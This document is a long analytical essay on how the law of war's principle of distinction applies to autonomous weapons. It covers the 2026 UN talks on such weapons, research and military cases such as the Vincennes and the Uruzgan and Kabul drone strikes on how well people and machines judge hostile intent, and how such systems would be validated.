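The central rule in the law of war is distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids directing attacks at civilians. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that the user can't direct at a specific military objective. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction as binding customary law.

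Wood (2026) stresses in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that these rules allow a commander to strike a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, provided that the commander has taken feasible steps to reduce the harm and that the harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. The commander may never aim at the civilians themselves.

Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a man whose sweating nobody can explain remains a civilian. This puts the burden on the attacker, whereas at American airports each unexplained sign brought a passenger a point closer to a search. The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the rule applied only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has told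 commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets.

Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. What is feasible depends on the time available and the danger. A soldier facing a speeding car may have a few seconds, while a drone crew that can watch a house for two days has to use some of that time to verify the target. A sign too weak to justify an attack may therefore still be a good reason to check further.

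### When a civilian takes part in the fighting

Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties do not define direct participation. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published guidance saying that an act must meet three tests to count as direct participation.

| Test | What the act must do | An act that meets it | An act that does not |
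|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that have protection from attack | Burying a bomb under a road that an army uses | Painting a slogan against the army on a wall |
| Direct causation | Cause that harm directly, or form an integral part of an operation that does | Carrying ammunition to a firing position | Working in the factory that made the ammunition |
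| Belligerent nexus | Be designed to support one side in the conflict against another | Blowing up a patrol for an insurgent group | Blowing up a lorry to steal its cargo |

The ICRC's guidance ties belligerent nexus to "the objective purpose of the act", so "designed to support" does not refer to what the person has in mind. The guidance distinguishes nexus from hostile intent, which it treats as a state of mind. (The US rules use "hostile intent" for a threat.) It adds that personal distress generally makes no difference. A man firing a mortar is taking a direct part in hostilities whether he is visibly terrified or calm.

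The exceptions depend on what a person knows or is free to do. The guidance gives the example of a driver who does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. He keeps his protection as a civilian, although soldiers may still stop or destroy the vehicle. Emotion does not help soldiers recognise him, because he has no reason to look nervous and a well-prepared bomber may not look nervous either.

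The guidance does not bind states, and the United States does not accept all of it. One dispute is over how long participation lasts. In the ICRC's view, a farmer who plants a bomb regains his protection from attack once he returns home, unless he has a continuing combat role in an armed group. Critics object that this lets him fight repeatedly and still be protected as a civilian between attacks.

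Participation is also often hard to see. Wood's examples are acting as a lookout, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone and carrying supplies. A lookout with a phone looks like anyone else with a phone. Wood recommends that a cautious army treat all such people as civilians until it has conclusive evidence against them. This follows Article 50, and it means accepting that some real lookouts will go unharmed.

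### People who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on an enemy who is in the attacker's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly hurt or sick to defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

The treaty protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". A soldier does this by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, or by coming out of cover with a white flag. The recognised signal for an aircrew is to waggle the wings, and for a ship to lower its flag. Heller notes that someone who privately wants to stop fighting but gives no sign remains a lawful target. Someone who gives the sign is protected even if the soldiers facing him suspect a trick, until he does something that shows it is one, such as reaching for his gun.

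The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Heller quotes, disagrees. He argues that the signs of surrender vary between countries and military units, so recognising them means recognising an intention. Heller has the better reading of the treaty, which makes surrender depend on an outward act. But if Sparrow is right that the signs vary, a soldier or machine that knows only one set might kill people who are trying to give up.

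The test for the wounded is whether they can still defend themselves, so a man who is bleeding heavily but still shooting is a lawful target. The treaty protects anyone whom an attacker "should" recognise as out of the fight, even if the attacker did not notice. Wood explains that this depends on what the attacker can see. Infantry clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and see his empty hands, so they must hold their fire even where a pilot passing quickly overhead could not know he was out of the fight. By the same reasoning, an army that puts a close-up camera on a drone would find it harder to claim that it could not have known.

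### What counts as evidence

| What the attacker must decide | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Whether someone belongs to enemy forces | Uniform, insignia, military vehicle, intelligence about his role |
| Whether he threatens imminent force | Weapon, distance, direction, reaction to warnings, recent attacks nearby |
| Whether a civilian is taking a direct part | The act, the harm it would cause, its connection to one side |
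| Whether he has surrendered | Dropped weapon, raised hands, white flag |
| Whether he is out of the fight | Whether he can still defend himself |
| Whether the harm to civilians would be excessive | Number of people nearby, military value of the target |

Almost everything in the right-hand column is conduct, capability or context. None of the decisions on the left depends on what a person feels. Emotion could matter only as an indirect clue, for example if fear made it more likely that a driver was about to attack. These rules do not prohibit soldiers from considering such a clue, and the US rules require them to consider all the facts. But the clue's value depends on how strongly it is linked to an attack, and studies of faces, lying and airport screening have found that link weak or have not tested it.

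None of these rules sets a numerical error rate either, and there are no agreed percentages for "reasonable certainty", "doubt", "feasible" or "excessive". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used similar language in 2003, when it tried a Bosnian Serb general over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that he is a combatant.

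Elliot Winter, a legal scholar who has written on autonomous weapons, proposed in 2022 that the test for excessive harm should compare the number of lives an attack would take with the number it would save. Heller replies that the harm and the benefit often can't be measured in the same units, as when an army has to weigh a town's vital infrastructure against one tank and its crew. If a fixed number were also used as the standard for identifying targets, an army might treat it as an allowance for mistakes.

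At the hypothetical checkpoint described earlier, fewer than 2% of the flagged vehicles were hostile, which clearly falls short of reasonable certainty even without a numerical threshold. It is much harder to say whether 80% or 90% would be enough, and the answer probably depends on what happens if the soldier waits.

### Relying on a method nobody has proved

The usual standard for judging a commander's mistakes comes from the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic after the Second World War. Rendulic had laid waste to the far north of Norway because he thought Soviet troops were about to pursue him through it. He was wrong, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him on the information he had. Under the Rendulic rule, a court assesses commanders on the information "reasonably available at the time of decision", as Wood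 quotes it.

This rule protects honest mistakes of fact. It should give less protection to a commander who uses a device that labels people hostile from their faces, knowing that no one has shown the labels to be accurate. That lack of proof is part of the information available to him. An official who bought such a device after reading the JASON panel's finding that no evidence supports inferring intent could hardly claim that its output gave his troops reasonable certainty.

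A private at a roadblock, by contrast, has probably never heard of JASON and may reasonably trust the equipment his army issues. Responsibility then lies mostly with those who chose the device and wrote the orders for its use. They could still use it lawfully for some purposes, such as deciding which cars to wave down first, if they told troops that a flag does not count as evidence for opening fire.

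### Whether machines can apply these rules

Some opponents of autonomous weapons share a premise with the companies that sell emotion detectors, which is that a person's emotions can help reveal their intent. In a 2012 report that Heller quotes, Human Rights Watch argued that intentions are key to distinguishing targets and that one way to learn a person's intentions is to understand their emotional state. It argued that only a soldier with emotions can do this. The researchers Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argued that a robot unable to tell fear from anger would have great difficulty assessing intent.

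Heller's main answer is that this objection overstates the role of intent, because most of the legal tests depend on outward signs. The evidence on faces also weakens the objection, because people can't reliably tell fear from anger in a stranger's face either. If distinction required that skill, human soldiers would fail too.

In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, arguing that a person's legal protection can change from one moment to the next and that judging it requires understanding the situation. A man with a rifle may be an insurgent, a shepherd guarding his flock or a fighter about to surrender. This argument doesn't depend on reading his face, so the weakness of the evidence on inferring emotions doesn't rebut it.

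Human Rights Watch offers a test case in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The organisation thinks a human would understand the scene, while a machine might classify them as two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller argues that if the guns are recognisably toys, the machine needs only to recognise them, and nobody may fire whatever the children feel. If the guns look real but the mother shouts something like "put your toys down", the machine needs only to interpret the words, and it may be able to do so in a language the soldier does not speak. If the guns look real and she shouts nothing useful, Heller accepts that a human would do better by recognising the game and guessing what she was afraid of.

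Here her fear does carry information, but only for someone who already understands that children are playing and that soldiers are dangerous. A program that labeled her "afraid" would not supply that understanding. Heller treats such scenes as rare, but they may be common in places where soldiers cannot identify fighters by their uniforms, such as village streets and checkpoints.

In a 2020 article that Heller cites, Winter concluded that machines could observe at least as well as people and had caught up with them at recognising objects. Wood nevertheless lists Winter among the critics of autonomous weapons. Recognising a rifle does not settle whether the man holding it is a lawful target, which requires judgement. Heller and Wood reply that this judgement often reduces to further recognition, such as whether the man is pointing the rifle at someone. Their reply describes a firefight well,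 but it does not fit a lookout with a phone or a man digging by the road.

Wood argues more broadly that critics misread the rule of distinction. It governs attacks by people, and rifles and bombs can't tell civilians from combatants. A weapon that recognizes targets poorly is therefore not unlawful in itself, though many uses of it would be. Using it might be lawful against tanks in a desert but not in a market.

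Wood illustrates this with an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city, important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. It contains soldiers and five to ten civilians, such as secretaries and cleaners. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the drone does not violate distinction, since the commander directs it at a military objective, and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal because it would kill more civilians.

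One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone picks him out and shoots him. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent and can't attack anyone in the legal sense, so responsibility stays with the commander, who is aiming at the headquarters in both cases. Wood's reply settles who is responsible, but perhaps not whether the commander did everything feasible to verify his targets. Article 57 might have required him to have a human check each image before the drone fired, if he could have done so. Wood doesn't consider that option when he compares the bomb with the drone.

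The example also shows how little Wood's argument supports a weapon that selects people by their expressions or manner. The commander in the example knows roughly how many civilians the drone will shoot and why. Wood considers a system's use lawful only if its users know what it does reliably, what it does badly, and in which situations it is likely to hit civilians. No one could know this about a weapon that treated fear or agitation as a sign of attack. And at a checkpoint, the alternative to such a weapon is usually a soldier who can wait or ask the driver a question, rather than a bomb.

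### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that limits particular kinds of arms. Between 2024 and 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) held 30 days of formal meetings to draft elements of a possible agreement. By December 2025 the group's draft mostly restated existing law (CCW GGE, 2025). It barred attacks on civilians, allowed the weapons only where users could comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context.

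In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. They warned that machines may soon select human targets on their own, which they regard as a moral limit that nobody should cross (*UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, Brussels Times, 2026).

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the report requires enough human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. A weapon that targeted people based on how nervous they looked would have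 trouble meeting the second requirement, though the chair's summary includes no rule specifically about judging people by appearance. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes, including the deletion of important paragraphs. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood the wording on control and judgement to create no new legal standard.

States then had to decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer suggested negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, a year later than a group of seven countries wanted. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

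The CCW works by consensus, however, so a few states can block a decision. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which holds that existing law is adequate. The conference instead told the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

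Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 98 states supported or were open to, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Meanwhile, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but the states at the talks disagree about whether it is enough.

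## How well soldiers and machines judge hostile intent from conduct

The law on using force depends mostly on what people do. Conduct is easier to see than emotion, but soldiers often have to decide what it means before anyone has come to harm. Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines would judge intent better than tired or frightened people. Whether they are right depends on how well people judge it, which psychologists have tested with video and military investigators have examined after mistaken attacks.

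### Predicting a fight from video

In the usual experiment, volunteers watch security-camera footage that stops abruptly, then say whether trouble was about to start. *What happens next?* (Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) used 100 scenes from British towns and cities. Eighteen led to fights or vandalism, 18 looked as similar as possible but led to no crime, and the other 64 were ordinary. Fifty professional observers and 50 untrained people rated every scene. Both groups could tell the scenes that led to crime from the rest, and gestures and body position were especially informative. *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour* (Crundall and Eyre-Jackson) reports that camera operators were right 69.5% of the time and students 72% on the 36 criminal and matching scenes.

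Crundall and Eyre-Jackson ran a similar experiment, showing 20 silent clips from Nottingham to 30 police officers and 30 members of the public. Ten of the clips ended just before an assault, a theft or an act of criminal damage. Participants correctly identified 73% of the crime clips and 65% of the harmless ones. They could not always see facial expressions, because the city council required the researchers to blur any face above a certain size. The police recognised more of the crime clips than the public did, but they were also much more inclined to predict a crime whether or not one was coming. When the screen went black immediately after a clip, leaving no final frame to study, the police seemed slightly better at telling the two kinds of clip apart, though this difference could be due to chance.

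These scores are far better than the 50.5% that people achieve when they judge lies from silent video. But half of the Nottingham clips showed scenes that led to a crime, a much higher share than a city's cameras would record. If one scene in 100 led to a crime, observers with the same accuracy would raise 73 correct alarms and about 3,465 false ones in 10,000 scenes, so about one alarm in 48 would be right.

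Grant and Williams (2011), in *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour*, tracked the eyes of 12 camera operators and 12 novices watching 24 scenes. The more accurate observers looked at the heads of people who were alone and at the bodies of people who were interacting. They were also good at seeing who belonged together. The operators were right 55.5% of the time and the novices 46.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant in these small groups.

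### Spotting a hidden weapon

People do worse when someone is trying to hide the threat. *Detecting a concealed weapon or threat is not easy* (2017), a university's account of research by Dawn Sweet and Christian Meissner, describes three experiments with police officers and students. In the first, participants watched a man walk into a courthouse and said whether he had a gun. They did somewhat better than chance, mostly because they judged correctly when he was unarmed.

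In the second experiment, officers and students watched three men with backpacks walk through a crowd. They were right 73% of the time about whether the group was hiding a device, but only 44% of the time about which man had it, where guessing would give 33%. In the third, the researchers told them that one of two men had a device and asked which. They were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Officers did no better than students in any of the three experiments, and in the third, less experienced officers did better than more experienced ones.

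Sweet blamed the training, which she said relies on anecdotes and unproven cues. In later work by Sweet and other colleagues, officers were worse than students at telling who was hiding a handkerchief. Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, reviewed four papers on the subject and found that most participants performed around chance, with professionals little better than others. They report one exception, Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's experiment, in which police beat the public by 55.7% to 49.6%. Those figures show how often people picked the right type of crime from four options, not how well they detected that a crime was coming.

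In *How robust is the evidence base*, a 2023 review for a British research centre on security threats, Marchment and Gill screened 7,033 studies and found 11 that tested whether people can recognise suspicious behaviour. They concluded that accuracy was around chance and that experts had no significant advantage. This conclusion is too pessimistic for street fights, where observers have been right about 70% of the time, but it fits concealed objects well. Part of the harm is already visible before a fight, as when a man in one of the Nottingham clips draws back his arm to punch, while a man with a bomb in his backpack tries to look like anyone else with a backpack.

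Rules of engagement cover both kinds of case. Judging a man who aims a rifle at a patrol is more like foreseeing the punch, while picking out a lookout or a car bomb is more like finding the backpack. Fewer tests have used military scenarios. In *Activity-Based Target Acquisition Methods for Use in Urban Environments* (2009), a dissertation on urban combat, 14 experts in threat detection were right about 61% of the scenarios they watched and 56% of those they read. Marchment and Gill found some evidence that knowing an area helps, an advantage that soldiers new to a foreign country lack.

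### An airliner, a convoy and a white Corolla

None of the volunteers in these experiments expected to be attacked. American forces did in three cases that the US military later investigated.

| | Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Uruzgan convoy, 2010 | Kabul car, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | Under four minutes | Nearly four hours | Eight hours |
| What happened | An aircraft flew towards a US warship, climbing, and did not answer warnings | Three vehicles drove together in the dark, stopped for prayers and turned west | A man collected a laptop bag and loaded water containers into a white Toyota |
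| How US forces read it | A fighter descending to attack | Insurgents manoeuvring to attack a US team | A bomber preparing his car |
| Who was there | Passengers on a scheduled flight to Dubai | Civilians travelling together for safety | An Afghan civilian going about his day |

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport shared with the Iranian air force. A sailor picked up a military identification signal, probably from an aircraft still on the ground there, and attributed it to the airliner. The crew then believed they were watching an F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings and got no answer. As the plane approached, a crewman reported to the captain, William Rogers, that it was descending. Rogers fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

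The aircraft had never descended. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's computer showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet. After consulting Navy doctors who had studied combat stress, the investigators concluded that the crewman had probably distorted the data without realising it, to fit an attack he already believed was under way, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, writes instead in *The Fog of War* that the ship's computer had reassigned the number by which Rogers knew the contact to an American jet that was descending. In this account, the crew correctly reported the jet's descent, and the report was mistaken for one about the airliner.

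David Carlson, commanding the frigate USS Sides nearby, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. He pointed his missile radar at it, because a fighter pilot with a radar warning receiver would probably react. The aircraft did not react, emitted none of an F-14's electronic signals and kept climbing, so Carlson judged it to be an airliner. He assumed the Vincennes had better information than he did and did not pass on his judgment.

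Rogers and Carlson interpreted silence from the same aircraft in opposite ways. Carlson's test was better because a fighter and an airliner would probably respond differently to his radar. Rogers's radio calls were much less useful for telling them apart, since an enemy pilot would ignore them and a busy airline pilot might not be listening to that frequency. Unlike Carlson, Rogers was also in the middle of a gun battle.

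In February 2010, a US Special Forces team near the village of Kohd in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, intercepted radio calls to attack the Americans. A drone crew in Nevada was watching three vehicles a few miles away. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) uses the transcript of the crew's conversations to show how they built a case for a strike. The crew identified three rifles, and image analysts in Florida agreed, but nobody in the vehicles was armed. The crew disputed the analysts' reports of children until the children were described as "adolescents". When the passengers got out to pray, the pilot took it as confirmation that they were hostile, saying "I mean seriously, that's what they do." When the vehicles turned west, away from the Americans, this was interpreted as "flanking".

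The vehicles were 21 km from Kohd when helicopters destroyed them. The passengers were Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban have persecuted, and had travelled at night in a group to avoid the Taliban. The attack killed up to 23 of them. The official inquiry found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). It also blamed command posts for failing to analyse the evidence properly. The US commander reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. A military spokesman, quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, said that the crew could see only the people in the back of a pickup truck and "did not report the ambiguity".

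Holder thinks the problem went beyond a careless crew. No one in the transcript mentions the law of war, but people do work through what the rules of engagement required: weapons, men of fighting age and hostile movement. Holder argues that because they concentrated on meeting these conditions, they never seriously considered that they might be watching civilians. The inquiry found no breach of the rules, which gives this argument some support. Holder accepts that one case can't show how common the pattern is.

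The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence had warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Afghanistan. A drone followed a white Corolla driven by a man named Ahmadi. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, his boss gave him a laptop bag, which matched what the analysts knew about the airport attack. He also filled large containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the analysts mistook them for explosives. The missile killed ten civilians.

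Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported that Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the review, found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". According to Janes, he told reporters that he had no reason to doubt the original intelligence and that the mistake was probably in connecting it to that house and car. Because the Pentagon classified his full report, outsiders know less about this case than about the other two. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) describes 66 partly redacted pages from an earlier inquiry, which the New York Times obtained by suing.

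The two drone crews watched for hours and still got it wrong. More time helps only if observers weigh each new act correctly. Suppose a car has a 2% chance of carrying a bomber, and its driver then does five things that a bomber and a civilian are equally likely to do, such as stopping for prayers or putting a bag on the back seat. The chance should stay at 2%. If the observers instead treat each act as twice as likely from a bomber, the odds double five times, from 1:49 to 32:49, and their estimate rises to about 40%. Each further act they misread this way would raise it again, even if the driver is innocent.

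The military investigated these three cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how often soldiers make such errors. They also don't include the opposite mistake, failing to recognize a real threat. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire back. The US Navy then told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing, and Rogers remembered the Stark when he fired.

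### Making people react

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to automate Carlson's approach of provoking a reaction and learning from it. According to DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, the programme of the same name (URSA) aimed to use drones and ground robots to find hostile people in cities and positively identify them before American troops came near. A human would make the final decision about any response.

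Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* reproduces DARPA's example of how URSA would work. A fixed sensor detects someone crossing a junction towards a military base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone with a loudspeaker warns him, and he runs into a building. When someone comes out of a door at the far end, URSA confirms he is the same man and sends a second drone. It sets off a flash-bang, which makes a loud noise and a bright flash, at a safe distance to get his attention, then repeats the warning more sternly. A third drone flies in front of him and shines a harmless laser dot on him. He keeps walking at the same pace and in the same direction. URSA then alerts its human supervisor and summarises what it saw, what it did and how he responded.

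In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*, Army Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, then acting deputy director of the DARPA office that ran URSA, compared the program's logic to that of a checkpoint. A van approaches at 55 miles an hour, and the soldiers have 15 seconds, or about 370 metres, to decide whether it is full of explosives or children. The van would look the same from outside either way, so the soldiers put up a stop sign, then send up a flare or fire warning shots, and learn from each response. Root said that a van that drives past several signs is still not necessarily a target, but at some point its driver has failed a number of tests.

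Root also noted that people may ignore a drone for innocent reasons, such as being deaf, being on a noisy street, or having a very good reason to be outside. Someone having a bad day might throw a rock at it. He added that angry suspects under interrogation are often the innocent ones, so a system that treated anger as a sign of guilt could flag the wrong people. He worried that the drones could terrorise people and make the situation worse. There was little data on how people react to drones, and he was "not convinced" that the idea would work.

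Root's reasoning was not entirely consistent. He said that after everyone had been given a chance to leave, "Anyone left would then have hostile intent," but a moment later he said that people who stayed might not be hostile. The second statement is right, and a soldier who remembers only the first could kill someone who stayed because they were hard of hearing.

URSA varies its signals so that one harmless cause is less likely to make a person fail every warning. A deaf man cannot hear a loudspeaker, but he can see a laser dot. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 people in a district are hostile. The first drone warning fails to turn back six of them and about 1,000 of the others, 400 of whom did not hear it. If a laser dot then turns back all 400, about 600 harmless people and six hostile ones remain, so about one in 100 of those remaining is a threat. The 600 have reasons to keep going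 that a different signal will not remove, such as a sick child at home or resentment of drones. A hostile person can also obey the warning and come back later.

The probes may still be worth using. Root preferred to think of URSA as a way to help civilians leave, and a warning does that even if the system's judgement of intent is useless. It could also give a patrol more than 15 seconds. But a probe can also cause the behaviour it is supposed to measure, since innocent people may run from a flash-bang.

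Wijn and colleagues (2017), in *Telling friend from foe*, reported that observers in the laboratory could more easily pick out people with hostile intentions when those people were exposed to environmental cues such as a noise. They reasoned that wrongdoers are more anxious and vigilant and so respond differently. *Failing to tell friend from foe* (2018), a reply in the same journal, argued that the data showed observers could not detect malicious intent under any of the conditions. Schenk (2018) and Ebben (2019, *Does It Show When Someone Has Hostile Intentions?*) repeated the experiment for student theses at the University of Twente and found no significant benefit from the cues. Student replications are modest evidence, and a drone overhead is a much stronger stimulus than a noise, but there is little published evidence that probing people reveals hostile intent.

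DARPA paid three teams for the first phase of URSA. For the second it kept one, led by the company SoarTech, and planned field tests from 2020 to spring 2022. Kitware, a software company on that team, announced that it would provide the programs that detect people, recognise them again and identify what they are doing. Neither Kitware's announcement nor DARPA's description of the programme gives accuracy figures or shows how often URSA mistook a harmless person for a threat, or whether its probes worked better than watching alone.

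### What a camera can recognise

Recognising an object is probably the easiest part of the job for a machine. Adiarte and colleagues, summarising recent reviews, report that the performance of software that looks for weapons in video still varies when the weapon is small or partly hidden, when there are several weapons or different types, and when the surroundings are complicated. They give no error rates, and the difficulties they list are common on a battlefield.

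People are fairly good at telling guns from neutral objects when they can see clearly. Barton, Bogar and Kovesdi found that police officers did so correctly 95% of the time and civilians 88% of the time. A machine could plausibly do better than both. It might also have helped in Uruzgan, where people saw three rifles that did not exist, if it had flagged the picture as too poor to tell.

Even if soldiers recognized weapons perfectly, they would still find it hard to identify fighters. In a hypothetical valley of 1,000 men, ten are fighters. Five of the fighters carry rifles openly, and so do 50 other men, who are guarding livestock or their homes. A machine as accurate as the police officers in Barton and colleagues' study would flag about 100 men, and a perfect machine would flag 55. Each group would include five fighters, so removing every recognition error raises the share of fighters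 among those flagged only from 5% to 9%. Both machines would miss the five fighters who do not carry rifles openly.

Actions are harder to recognise than objects because the order of events matters. Pictures of a man putting down a rifle, viewed in reverse, can look nearly the same as pictures of a man picking one up. The vision-language models in Agarwal and colleagues' tests seemed to largely ignore the order of the frames. A model that did the same when used to recognise surrender could confuse a man who is giving up with one who is about to fight. Newer models and programs designed for video may do much better, but a high score on still pictures would not show that they do.

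A machine that recognised digging perfectly still could not tell from the digging alone whether a man was burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. It could learn the difference only from examples in which someone had checked the hole. Learning to tell civilians from fighters also requires checked examples, and military footage may be a poor source of them. If nobody had inspected the wreckage in Uruzgan, the video could have entered a training set labelled as an insurgent convoy with three rifles, and a network trained on it would have learned to repeat the crew's mistake.

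### Better than which soldier?

Defenders of such systems can accept nearly all of this and reply that people are also bad at judging hostile intent. Root said that URSA would certainly make mistakes but would be "better than the nothing we have now". If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, and no more soldiers died as a result, it would be hard to justify rejecting it because it is imperfect.

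But whether a machine does better depends heavily on the soldier it is compared with. A machine that was right 60% of the time would clearly improve on people guessing which of two men has a bomb. At the checkpoint with one hostile vehicle in 1,000, it would still flag about 400 harmless vehicles out of every 1,000. In the Gulf, a machine might have judged better than Rogers without matching Carlson, who judged the same aircraft correctly from a less advanced ship. A fair test would also compare the machine with a soldier who has more time, better information or an armoured place to wait, since armies can spend money on those instead.

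An average can also hide where the errors fall. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 encounters, of which 900 are easy (such as a tank in open desert) and 100 are hard (such as a driver who ignores a warning).

| | Errors in 900 easy cases | Errors in 100 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Machine alone | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Machine for easy cases, soldier for hard ones | 9 | 20 | 29 |

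Machines judge hostile intent more accurately than soldiers overall, but less accurately in hard cases, where a civilian is most likely to be the target. Dividing the cases between soldiers and machines works better than relying on either alone, but only if someone can tell in advance which cases are hard. This can go wrong, as it did in Uruzgan, where the crew mistook a hard case for an easy one.

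The total also depends on whose deaths are counted. Counting only an army's own losses favors a machine that fires early, while counting only civilian deaths favors one that never fires. After the Stark, the US Navy gave more weight to the danger of waiting, which contributed to the deaths of the passengers of Flight 655. The count can also leave out harm short of death, such as the fear of people whom drones repeatedly stop and question.

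Nobody knows the human error rate well enough to compare soldiers and machines precisely. In Uruzgan, commanders had ample evidence of civilian casualties but did not report it for nearly 12 hours. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. If armies fail to record many of their mistakes, soldiers look more accurate than they are and the standard for machines becomes too strict. A developer who tested a machine only on clear daytime video would overestimate the machine's accuracy instead.

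Replacing a soldier with a machine may also change how many people are judged. A system that makes half as many errors per person but watches ten times as many people will make five times as many errors in total. Its errors may also repeat, because every copy of a program has the same faults. Soldiers share prejudices too, but they sometimes correct one another. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women were in the convoy.

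The best evidence for machines in these cases comes from the Vincennes. The investigators believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's computer. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, since the aircraft would still have been silent and heading straight for the ship. He noted that the system's makers had never claimed it could identify types of aircraft. But he thought the Navy should consider showing on the ship's large screens whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending". The machine would not have to judge intent, and the display might have let somebody in the room contradict the man who said the plane was coming down.

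## How an autonomous system would have to be validated

Navy engineers can test a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing by comparing it with the aircraft's altimeter. No comparable instrument exists for hostile intent, so a developer who claims that a weapon can recognise it would need another kind of proof. The current rules do not specify most of the details of that proof.

### What US policy requires

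The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 version, calls the 2023 version the first major update. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon had not released a revision by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), so the 2023 version still appears to apply.

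The directive requires realistic testing "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is a demanding standard for a system said to recognise intent, because an attacker's easiest countermeasure is to look harmless. But the directive never mentions hostile intent and sets no pass mark. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon keeps unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The directive does put an official in charge of research priorities that include minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

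Under the directive, unintended engagements include the use of force against people whom commanders did not mean to target. If a commander sends out a weapon to attack anyone with hostile intent and it kills a farmer, that is an unintended engagement, but it is counted as one only if someone establishes that he was a farmer.

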